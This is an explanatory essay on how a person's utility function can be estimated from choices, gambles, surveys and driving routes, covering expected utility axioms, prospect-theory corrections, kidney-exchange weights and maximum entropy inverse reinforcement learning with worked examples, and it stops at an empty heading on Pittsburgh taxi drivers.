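# Estimating a Human Utility Function and Using the Estimate to Check and Improve AI Alignment Methods

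## What a human utility function is and what evidence there is for it

A human utility function represents one person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes that person prefers more. Economists use such functions to predict what people will buy or accept. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, are also interested in them because building a machine to serve someone requires some account of what that person wants. Researchers have to infer the numbers from people's actions and statements, which do not always agree.

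Suppose a man tells his friends that he wants to be in bed by eleven. He manages it on five nights out of thirty. On the other twenty-five he plays a video game until one in the morning, and the next day he regrets the second hour of play but not the first. His statements suggest that he wants to go to bed at eleven, his choices usually suggest one, and his regret suggests midnight. (The conflict between sleeping on time and playing comes from a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Using lying to detect human values*. The hours and the regret are added here for illustration.)

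### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as judging A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. A preference is therefore always a comparison. Knowing that the man likes sleep isn't enough to tell us what he prefers, because we also need to know what he would give up for it. On this definition, a preference is also a judgement, whereas a choice is an action. Many economists drop that distinction and infer a person's preferences directly from their choices, an approach called revealed preference. On that approach, the man mostly prefers one o'clock, and there is little left to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* argues against fully equating preferences with choices, because people have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as winning one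 lottery prize rather than another. Alignment researchers often leave the matter open. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most of them never define values and use "preferences" in their place.

If a person can rank a finite set of outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed but no loops, we can always assign the outcomes numbers that follow the ranking. These numbers, called ordinal utilities, represent only the order, so we can't use their averages to compare risky options. Suppose one fair coin toss gives outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But replacing the 5 with 10 preserves the order and raises the second toss's average to 5.

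We need gambles to measure how far apart two outcomes are in someone's preferences. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the two options seem equally good to them. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

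John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 when this procedure gives coherent answers. They put four conditions on a person's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: faced with any two options, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
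- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when we mix both, in the same proportion, with any third option.

They proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose probability-weighted average ranks every lottery as the person does.

Real people break these conditions, and it is not always clear that they are wrong to. The standard case against independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Removing the 66 percent chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a choice between a 34 percent chance of $2,400 and a 33 percent chance of $2,500, and here many people choose the larger prize. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money yields both choices.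 Completeness is also disputed. The entry on preferences mentions a person who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends the objection to any use of a utility function to represent human values, since some values may have no common measure. At the least, an estimated utility function only approximates a person's preferences, because no utility function represents them exactly.

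Even for a person who meets every condition, the theorem fixes the utilities only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. Multiply the holiday utilities by 4 and add 1, so that Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5. The lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff is now worth 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 1 = 4, still exactly the value of Bangkok. Any such change preserves her preferences, because probabilities add up to one, so a constant added to every outcome adds the same constant to every lottery, and a positive multiplier stretches all the gaps by the same factor. "Bangkok is worth 4 to her" therefore means nothing by itself, but the ratio of two gaps does have meaning. On either scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. We also can't compare people this way without some further assumption, because two travellers with identical numbers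 may differ enormously in how much the holidays matter to them.

### Rewards and the planner

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, uses a reward function, which is closely related to a utility function. It gives a number to each state the program can be in, or to each action in each state. The goal is to maximize the sum of these rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The utility of a whole evening is then the sum of smaller rewards. Say the man's first hour of play is worth 3 to him, the second hour is worth 1, and each hour of lost sleep subtracts 2 the next day. Going to bed at eleven totals 0, midnight totals 1, and one o'clock totals 0, so midnight is best.

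This framework doesn't fit people perfectly. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on training language models with human feedback, that reinforcement learning treats the reward for a given state and action as fixed, while human preferences change with experience.

If stopping at midnight is best for the man but he plays until one, his reward function alone doesn't determine his behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the other component the planner. The planner is a function that maps a reward function to a policy, which describes what the person does in every situation. It contains all of the person's skill at getting what they want and every bias and lapse. In the paper's notation, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy.

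An observer sees only π. If the man values sleep but his planner ignores tomorrow, only the play counts, with totals of 0, 3 and 4 for the three bedtimes, so he goes to bed at one. A man with a faultless planner who places no value on sleep would also go to bed at one. The first man would be grateful for a device that switched the game off at midnight and the second would be furious, but their behaviour is the same. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough by itself to determine which pair of planner and utility function is correct. Every method of estimating a utility function therefore assumes something about the planner, whether or not its users state the assumption.

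### Noisy rationality

By far the most common assumption is that people choose better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a single model for many kinds of human feedback. With utilities u, the probability that a person picks option A is

P(A) = exp(β·u(A)) / Σ exp(β·u(X)),

where the sum runs over every option X on offer, A included. The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best. The noise is the inverse, 1/β. Psychologists and economists use the same formula, often under the name of Boltzmann rationality. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from a modest premise, that a person's choices come on average within some fixed distance of the best available and that we should assume nothing beyond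 this.

When there are only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(A) − u(B)))).

The choice probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities. With noise of 1, the person picks the better option 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1 and 88 percent of the time when it is 2. When the gap is 0, they pick each option half the time. An estimator works backwards from choices to the gap, which at the same noise level is the natural logarithm of the odds. Someone who picks A 75 percent of the time, or at odds of three to one, has a gap of about 1.1 in favour of A.

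A gap of 2 with noise of 2 gives the same 73 percent choice rate as a gap of 1 with noise of 1, because the rate depends only on the gap divided by the noise. So we can't tell from these choices whether someone cares a great deal and chooses carelessly, or cares half as much and chooses with twice the precision. This does little harm when we study one person answering one kind of question, since utility has no natural unit, and researchers commonly set the noise to 1 and measure utility in units of it. It becomes a problem when they pool different kinds of evidence. Showing a robot how to do a task is often harder than saying which of two attempts was better, so the noise differs, and using one value for both gives the noisier source too much weight.

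Overestimating how reliably people choose also does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true utility gap between two options is 1 and a person picks the worse one. If β is 1, the probability of this mistake is 27 percent. Someone who assumes that β is 10 would calculate a probability of about one in 22,000, and would reject the true utilities rather than accept that the person made a mistake. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports this asymmetry in simulations, proves a general version of it, and recommends assuming, when in doubt, that people are less reliable than they seem. It is better still to measure β by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursue it.

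None of this solves the problem of the man with the video game. Noisy rationality assumes that errors are random, but his all go in the same direction. He stayed up late on twenty-five nights and went to bed early on five, so the odds are five to one and the model estimates that the utility of one o'clock is 1.6 higher than that of eleven. If the late nights are a mistake, more nights of data will only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that using a measured β improves the estimates even for people with systematic biases, which is a good reason to measure it. But better estimates on average don't mean the method can distinguish staying up out of habit from staying up because he wants to.

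### Where the evidence comes from

Jeon and colleagues treat almost any human behaviour as a choice, as long as we can specify what else the person could have done and what outcome each option leads to. For example, someone who switches off a robot is taken to prefer that it stop rather than finish. This approach is useful mainly because it shows where we make assumptions when interpreting behaviour, which differs for each kind of evidence.

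The cleanest evidence comes from controlled choices, in which an experimenter offers people a fixed set of options and records what they choose. Using these choices to estimate a utility function assumes that people understand the options as the experimenter describes them and would choose the same way outside the experiment.

Everyday actions have higher stakes and are unscripted, but the observer has to guess which options the person saw and what the person believed about them. The entry on preferences gives an example of how this goes wrong. A polite guest declines an apple when it is the last fruit in the bowl, but takes it when there is also an orange. An observer who records only "apple" and "nothing" will see her preference flip for no apparent reason. The entry also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people act on commitments as well as on their own welfare. If the man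 stays up because he promised his teammates, his choices predict his behavior well but are poor evidence of what is good for him.

Anyone who uses ratings, where people score items one by one, has to assume that a 7 means the same thing at the end of a long session as at the start. Lambert doubts this is true of people who label text for AI companies, because their preferences can shift as they work through many examples, and even the visual layout of the options influences them.

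Using self-reports as evidence requires assuming that people know their own preferences and are willing to disclose them. We can also treat an answer as behaviour, which people may choose for reasons such as privacy or status. This easily explains false answers, but it gives up the claim that people have special access to their own preferences. We also learn about regret mostly from self-reports, and using it as evidence requires the further assumption that people judge an experience more accurately afterwards than during it.

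To measure a utility function in the brain, we need to know which process to measure. The AI Alignment Forum's *Utility Extraction* describes a proposal by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm that starts from two valuation systems, one based on habit and the other on deliberate planning, and treats inconsistent choices as cases where something other than planning determined the choice. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* focuses instead on the mental representations that encode the brain's value function. Either idea might one day explain the man's late nights. But we would still have to judge whether the deliberate system represents what he wants and the habitual one doesn't, because brain scans can't determine that.

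In ordinary life these sources agree well enough that we rarely notice the assumptions. Stuart Armstrong's *Why we need a theory of human values* (2018) explains that people who regret something also tend to complain about it and avoid it next time. He compares this to a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where a barometer and a thermometer are practically interchangeable. In other kinds of weather, they would not be. Armstrong expects powerful AI to move people into situations unlike those in which their choices, statements and regrets used to match. He thinks some of this change is desirable, since a world without absolute poverty would be one such situation.

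### Three uses of an estimate

How good an estimate has to be depends on its use. One use is to predict what a person will do, and for that it does not matter whether the numbers describe his wishes or his habits. For example, "he will play until one" is a fine prediction either way.

Another is to give an AI system its goal. The difference matters a lot here, because a system that treated whatever the man chose as what he wanted would help him stay up.

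An estimate can also serve as a reference standard for judging and correcting other methods, for example when a person's statements and choices conflict. Armstrong intends this as one use of U_H, his name for a single utility function constructed from one person's preferences. This use may require less accuracy than giving a system the estimate as its goal, because a system that maximises an estimate searches through every outcome it can reach and tends to settle on one that the estimate rates too highly. A standard only has to separate good from bad among the few candidates that other methods propose, so it can be wrong about most outcomes and still be useful, provided nobody optimises the candidates against it.

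## Utilities measured in choice experiments about money, health and kidney transplants

### Bets on poker dice

In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) made one of the first attempts to measure utility functions with lotteries. They used poker dice and small change to estimate what sums of money were worth to ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen. Moscati describes their method in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*.

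Each subject got a dollar at the start of a session. The experimenters showed a card listing a poker-dice hand, such as 66431, and a sum of money. Subjects could refuse the bet or roll five dice. A roll that beat the hand won the sum on the card, and any other roll lost 5 cents. The experimenters told everyone the true odds of beating each hand.

A utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so Mosteller and Nogee could set the utility of no change at 0 and that of losing 5 cents at −1. Suppose someone is indifferent between refusing and accepting a bet that wins the sum M with probability p. Then

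p·u(M) + (1 − p)·(−1) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

The right-hand side is the odds against winning. If a player beats a certain hand one time in six, the odds are 5 to 1 against, so the sum that makes a person indifferent about playing against that hand has a utility of 5 for them. The experimenters used seven hands, with odds against of roughly 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101, to get seven points on each subject's curve, and joined the points with straight lines.

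When the chance of winning is one in six, a prize of 25 cents makes the bet fair in money terms. Suppose a student is indifferent between taking and refusing the bet only when the prize reaches 35 cents. Then 35 cents has a utility of 5 for him, whereas it would have a utility of 7 for someone who valued every cent equally. His utility curve flattens as the sums grow, which economists call risk aversion. The students' curves tended to have this shape, while the Guardsmen's tended to steepen, so the Guardsmen would accept bets on worse than fair terms.

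The point of indifference was hard to find because people either accept a bet or refuse it. Mosteller and Nogee drew on the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone's observation that people who compare the same two stimuli several times don't always give the same answer. They offered the same bets repeatedly and looked for the sum at which a subject accepted half the time. They varied the money and kept the odds fixed, because most people understand money better than probabilities. This worked for fourteen of the fifteen subjects. The other, an undergraduate, chose too erratically for them to fit a curve.

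They then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets, in which the card showed two hands and the winnings depended on whether the subject beat both or only the weaker one. They wrote that the predictions "are not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who had advised Mosteller on the design, thought the results justified mild optimism about expected utility theory, according to which people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Critics such as Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg thought the results inconclusive, or doubted that they would carry over to more realistic situations.

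Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, raised the more specific objection that the calculation uses the stated odds. If a subject treats one chance in six as though it were one in four, the utility of his indifference sum is 3 instead of 5. Edwards found that bettors' subjective probabilities differ from the stated ones. The equation then has two unknowns, the utility and the subjective probability, and a single indifference point can't determine both.

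Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried to avoid this problem at Stanford in 1954, in an experiment with nineteen students. They looked for an event that subjects treated as equally likely to happen or not, and found one using a die with nonsense syllables on its faces. When every bet depends on such an event, the probabilities cancel, so indifference between "x or y" and "z or w" means that u(x) + u(y) = u(z) + u(w), whatever the subject thinks about odds in general. This was an improvement, but the approach worked less well when the prizes weren't money. The next year Davidson and Suppes had seven music students choose between gambles for classical records, and so many of the choices were circular that even ranking the records was difficult. Moscati thinks the students probably found the records too similar.

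### The standard gamble

Health economists ask the same kind of question about illness, with death in place of the lost nickel. One common method is the standard gamble, also known as the probability equivalence method. It goes like this:

1. The interviewer describes a state of health and a length of time, for example 24 years with some problems walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety.
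2. The person imagines a choice between living those 24 years in that state for certain and taking a treatment that brings 24 years of full health with probability p and death otherwise.
3. The interviewer raises or lowers p until the two seem equally good.
4. Death counts as 0 and full health as 1, so the treatment is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The state of health must be worth the same.

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues put this question to 65 economics students in Murcia (*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, 2005). The median answer was 0.68 for the state just described and 0.57 for a worse state in which the person also could not work or study. Health economists commonly multiply such a number by the years spent in the state to get quality-adjusted life years. By this measure, 24 years at 0.68 are worth about 16 years of full health. This lets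 us compare a treatment that relieves pain with one that prolongs life.

The multiplication makes sense only if a state has the same value per year however long it lasts, and the students' answers don't fit this assumption well. The median for the milder state was 0.58 when it lasted 13 years and 0.72 when it lasted 38.

The result of a second check is harder to explain away. In a later session, the experimenters took the probability each student had given and asked how many years in the same health state, for certain, would be as good as that gamble. A student who follows expected utility theory would give the number of years in the original question. For the milder state, the median answers were 17, 27 and 42 years, when the original numbers were 13, 24 and 38. The two procedures ought to measure the same thing, but Hershey and Schoemaker had found in the 1980s, in *Probability Versus Certainty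 Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, that asking for a probability gives systematically higher utilities than asking for a sure equivalent.

The analysis also assumes that more years of life are always better, but 19 of the 65 students made choices about the worse state that implied otherwise. The experimenters excluded them from the analysis of that state, even though these students gave it the lowest utilities.

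### Correcting the answers with prospect theory

Prospect theory is a description of how people choose under risk, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed as an alternative to expected utility. On their account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and they mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. They also don't take probabilities at face value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. They proposed the formula

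w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where w(p) is the weight a person gives to a probability p. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and they found that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed using this to correct people's answers. Suppose a woman says that her illness is as good as a 0.90 chance of full health with a 0.10 chance of death. Taken at face value, her answer gives the illness a utility of 0.90. But if she weights probabilities as the formula describes, she gives the 0.90 chance a weight of less than 0.90. With γ at 0.61, that weight is w(0.90) = 0.90^0.61 / (0.90^0.61 + 0.10^0.61)^(1/0.61) ≈ 0.938/1.318, or about 0.71. If we leave loss aversion aside and treat full health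 and the illness as gains over death, the corrected utility of her illness is also about 0.71.

To include loss aversion, we need her reference point. Bleichrodt and colleagues argue that people take an outcome that stays fixed while they answer, which in the standard gamble is the certain state of illness. Full health is then a gain and death a loss. Write u for the utility of the illness. She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

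w⁺(p)·(1 − u) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u, so u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)).

Here λ is 2.25, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses. The 0.10 chance of death gets a weight of about 0.17, so u = 0.712/(0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or about 0.65. Other answers change by different amounts:

| Chance of full health at indifference | Utility corrected for weighting only | Utility corrected for weighting and loss aversion |
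|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the woman's condition has a utility of 0.90, curing her for ten years adds the equivalent of one year in full health. If the utility is 0.65, it adds the equivalent of three and a half years. That difference could easily change whether a health service pays for her treatment.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker prefer to interview people and let them reconsider conflicting answers. They recommend the corrected utilities when such interviews aren't possible. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between utilities measured by asking for a probability and those measured by asking for a sure equivalent.

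The later experiment in Murcia was a harder test because it compared five methods, including two in which both options were gambles. Without correction, six to nine of the ten comparisons between methods showed significant differences, depending on the state of health and the number of years. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters for prospect theory, four to seven still did, and one to four did when Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted the parameters to the students' own answers. This was the best result of any theory they tried, but prospect theory also had the most parameters to adjust, and they chose the values to make the methods agree.

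For gains, the fitted values of γ were between 0.73 and 0.95, so these students distorted probabilities less than Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had. With a γ of 0.79, one of the fitted values, the woman's 0.90 is corrected to 0.83 instead of 0.71, again leaving loss aversion aside. Correcting one person's answers with a γ estimated from other people can therefore produce an error of more than a tenth of the whole scale.

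### Error or preference

Suppose the woman is now unconscious, and her surgeon can perform an operation with a 0.75 chance of full health and a 0.25 chance of death. He should operate if her illness has the corrected utility of 0.71, but not if it has a utility of 0.90. She in effect told an interviewer that she would refuse any operation with less than a 0.90 chance of success, so a surgeon who relies on the corrected utility would take a risk with her life that she said she would not take.

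The defence of the correction starts from the claim that expected utility is the right theory of how to decide under uncertainty, even though it describes people's actual choices badly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) quotes Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker as attributing inconsistent answers to "deficiencies in our measurement instruments", which don't capture the client's values perfectly. On this view, the woman's values fit the theory, and the interview measured them inaccurately. A good argument for the correction is that taking her 0.90 at face value also relies on a model of how she answers. Step four of the standard gamble assumes that she answers as expected utility theory requires, and we know that most people don't. Since some model is needed either way, it may as well be an accurate one.

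Infante and colleagues accept that people choose inconsistently, but dispute that we can tell which of the inconsistent choices is the mistake. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. Loss aversion explains the gap, but not whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Setting the loss aversion parameter to its "unbiased" value therefore assumes an answer to that question.

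Their deeper objection is that the correction assumes an inner rational agent, a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in one. They imagine a man named Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front of the counter. With perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control, Joe would know everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasures of cake. He might still find that neither is better all things considered, and he would violate no principle of reasoning by continuing to take whichever is in front. If so, he has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for the correction to recover.

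They do accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Consumers facing complicated electricity tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. It's safe to assume that they would rather pay less for the same electricity, since prices rank the tariffs objectively.

Probability weighting is difficult because it resembles both cases. Probabilities are objective, as prices are. If the woman hears "0.90" and believes that the operation fails three times in ten, she is wrong about a fact, and correcting it helps her. But she may understand 0.90 and still feel that a small chance of dying should get more weight than its probability. That is an attitude to risk that she might stand by after an hour's discussion. The same formula with the same γ fits her answers either way. The correction does make two methods agree, which supports prospect theory as a description of how people answer, but this doesn't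 show which of its parameters they would reject as mistakes.

Asking the patient would help. Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, at first made the inconsistent pair of choices in Allais's problem himself. The choices still attracted him afterwards, but on reflection he decided to follow his axioms. He thought that everyone who accepts such a theory has to work through the cases where it seems to give them the wrong answer, and that deduction will rarely settle those cases. This is the best argument for Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's preference for interviews. It also makes the automatic correction seem weakest where they recommend it, for patients who can't be interviewed. Even an interview may lead the patient to form a new preference instead of revealing one she already had, but she would have formed it herself.

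### Weights for a kidney exchange

The estimates above concern what people want for themselves. Researchers have also used choice experiments to estimate how people think others should be treated, and kidney transplants are the most developed case. Many patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is not a compatible donor. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but often several sets tie, each with different patients.

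In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to break the ties. They first asked people which patient characteristics would be acceptable to consider, then built profiles from three of them. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. For each pair, participants chose which patient should get the only available kidney.

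The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into weights. In this model, the chance of choosing profile i over profile j is w_i/(w_i + w_j), where each weight is the exponential of a utility. The young, healthy patient who rarely drinks got a weight of 1, and the old patient with a history of cancer who drinks heavily got about 0.003.

The modified algorithm still maximises the number of transplants first. It then picks the set of swaps with the highest total weight from those that reach this maximum. The public's judgements therefore change who gets a transplant but can't reduce the number of transplants in a given round of matching. In simulations, patients with favoured profiles were more likely to find a match than under the original algorithm, and those with disfavoured profiles were less likely.

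The simulations also showed that the exact weights hardly mattered, as long as the profiles stayed in the same order. In principle, changing the weights can change the algorithm's choice even if the order stays the same. Suppose it has to choose between saving two patients with weights of 1 and 0.003 and saving two with weights of 0.1 each. It picks the first pair, because its total weight is 1.003 and the other pair's is 0.2. If we change the weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.003 to 4, 3 and 1, it picks the second pair, whose total is now 6 against 5. Such conflicts were evidently too rare or too minor to change the overall results. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a rough estimate as a tie-breaker, since the order of eight profiles is much easier to get right than the differences between their weights.

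But a single set of weights for the public may not describe any member of it. If 80 percent of answers favour patient A over patient B, everyone may lean mildly towards A, or four people in five may be certain about A and the fifth equally certain about B. The pooled model gives the same weights in both cases. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) uses survey data from the same research group at Duke University to estimate how preferences vary across people, and then draws weights at random from that distribution as the algorithm runs. The algorithm therefore breaks some ties in line with a minority view, which average weights would always overrule.

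### Asking the same question again

Mosteller and Nogee offered their subjects the same bets many times because they expected the answers to vary, but surveys about moral questions usually ask each question only once. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same kidney transplant questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In the controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time on average. The spread between individuals was about as large as the average, so some people hardly ever changed their answers while others often did. People changed their answers more often on questions that they found more difficult and took longer to answer.

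The noisy-choice model can account for much of this inconsistency. Someone who often reverses her choice between two patients probably sees little difference between them, and a survey has to ask her the same question more than once to measure how little. Repeated questions also help distinguish the two publics in the example above, because people will sometimes switch if their preference is mild but not if they are certain.

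Some changes in people's answers are harder to treat as noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues questioned more than 400 people about kidney patients in three to five sessions, and found that they changed their answers to repeated questions around 6 to 20 percent of the time. They also fitted a model of each participant's decisions in each session. For several participants the model shifted between sessions, as it would if someone came to care less about a patient's drinking and more about age. Models trained on the earlier answers became worse at predicting the later ones. The later answers should replace the earlier ones if the participant thought about the question and changed her mind, but not if she was just tired. An estimator that treats every reversal as random error will average the earlier and later answers, and may produce weights that she never held.

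## Preferences inferred from the routes people take

Choice experiments only cover the questions someone thinks to ask. Everyday actions supply far more evidence, and an observer can collect it without interrupting anyone. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for the case where that behaviour is optimal. Driving is a convenient test case because a road map shows which other routes the driver could have taken.

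### Many reward functions for one route

Suppose each road segment s gives the driver a reward R(s), and the value V(s) of a segment is its own reward plus all the rewards that follow on the way, with later ones shrunk by a factor γ at each step. At a junction, the best action a is the one that maximises

R(s) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′),

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching segment s′. The first term is the same whichever way the driver turns, so it drops out. If the driver takes action a*, then for every alternative a we need

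Σ P(s′|s,a*)·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's condition, which requires the driver's turn to lead somewhere at least as valuable as any other turn would. Any reward function that satisfies this condition at every junction explains the driver's behaviour perfectly.

A reward of zero on every road always satisfies the condition that the driver's route have at least as high a value as any other, because every route then has a value of zero. Such a driver doesn't care which route she takes, so any route she takes counts as optimal.

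Even after we rule out the zero function, different utility functions can explain the same choices. Suppose a woman always drives to work on a highway that takes 10 minutes and has two left turns, instead of an avenue that takes 12 minutes and has none. She may care only about time. She may also dislike left turns, as long as each one bothers her less than an extra minute of driving. Or she may like the view from the highway. All three explanations fit her commute, and watching her repeat it won't tell us which is right.

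Researchers therefore add a criterion for choosing among the functions that fit. Martin describes an early one: pick the reward function that makes the gap between the best action and the second best as wide as possible. This rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, but it assumes that people care a lot about whatever they do. For the woman on the highway, the widest gap comes from giving left turns the smallest penalty the method allows, or even a reward, and nothing in her behaviour supports that.

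### Fitting three routes with two features

Real drivers also vary their routes. Suppose a man makes the same trip a hundred times:

| Route | Minutes | Left turns | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 10 | 2 | 60 |
| Avenue | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Back streets | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The back streets take longer than the highway and have just as many left turns, so they can be optimal only if the driver doesn't care how long the trip takes. But then the avenue can be equally good only if he doesn't care about left turns either. If we assume that all hundred trips were optimal, then we again infer a reward of zero.

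Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that demand and assign each route a probability. They require the probabilities to reproduce the average features of the observed trips, here 10.8 minutes and 1.4 left turns. They match averages because of a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. If the driver's reward is a weighted sum of minutes and left turns, his average reward depends only on the averages of those two features. Anyone who matches both averages therefore does exactly as well as the driver, mistakes included, whatever his weights are and even if we never learn them.

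When there are many routes, many sets of probabilities match the averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the set with the highest entropy, −Σ P·ln P, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The idea is to avoid favouring any route for reasons that the features don't supply. To find this set, we attach a multiplier to each requirement (θ₁ for minutes, θ₂ for left turns and λ for the probabilities adding up to one) and set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

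−ln P − 1 + θ₁·minutes + θ₂·turns + λ = 0.

Solving for P gives

P(route) = exp(θ₁·minutes + θ₂·turns) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the routes. This is the noisy-rationality formula with β set to 1, applied to whole routes, and the multipliers have become the reward weights.

In the example, we can calculate the weights directly from the table. The highway and the back streets differ only by two minutes, and he takes the highway six times as often, so 2θ₁ = −ln 6 and θ₁ is about −0.90. The avenue and the back streets differ only by two left turns, and he takes the avenue three times as often, so 2θ₂ = −ln 3 and θ₂ is about −0.55. The fitted probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give averages of 10.8 minutes and 1.4 left turns, as required. By this estimate, a left turn bothers him as much as an extra 0.55/0.90 of a minute, or about 37 seconds.

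A city has too many routes for this shortcut, so Ziebart and colleagues start with arbitrary weights and improve them in steps. The slope of the likelihood for each weight is the observed average of its feature minus the average that the current weights predict. If both weights start at zero, all three routes are equally likely, with averages of 11.33 minutes and 1.33 left turns. The man spends less time driving than that, so the weight on minutes falls. He also makes slightly more left turns, so the weight on left turns rises at first, which would mean he likes them. But when the weight on minutes reaches −0.5, with the weight on left turns still close to zero, the highway has become so likely that the predicted average is about 1.6 left turns. This is more than he makes, so the weight on left turns starts to fall. The steps end when both predicted averages match the observed ones. When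 the outcome of each action is certain, as it is on a road map, the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at weights that are only locally best.

The algorithm computes the predicted averages without listing every route, which would take far too long. It works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip from each junction. The relative sizes of these sums give the probability of each turn. The algorithm then works forwards from the start to find the expected number of visits to each road.

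Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole routes because modeling each turn separately can give equally good routes different probabilities. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A model that applies noisy rationality at each junction gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Their model gives each route a probability of one third.

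One problem with this is that the estimate depends on how we count routes. Suppose the highway has two parallel carriageways with the same travel time and turns, and we list them separately with 30 trips each. The highest-entropy probabilities are then 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Each carriageway is only three times as likely as the back streets, so θ₁ shrinks in magnitude to −0.55. The estimated extra travel time the man would accept to avoid a left turn rises from 37 seconds to a minute, even though his driving hasn't changed.

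### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

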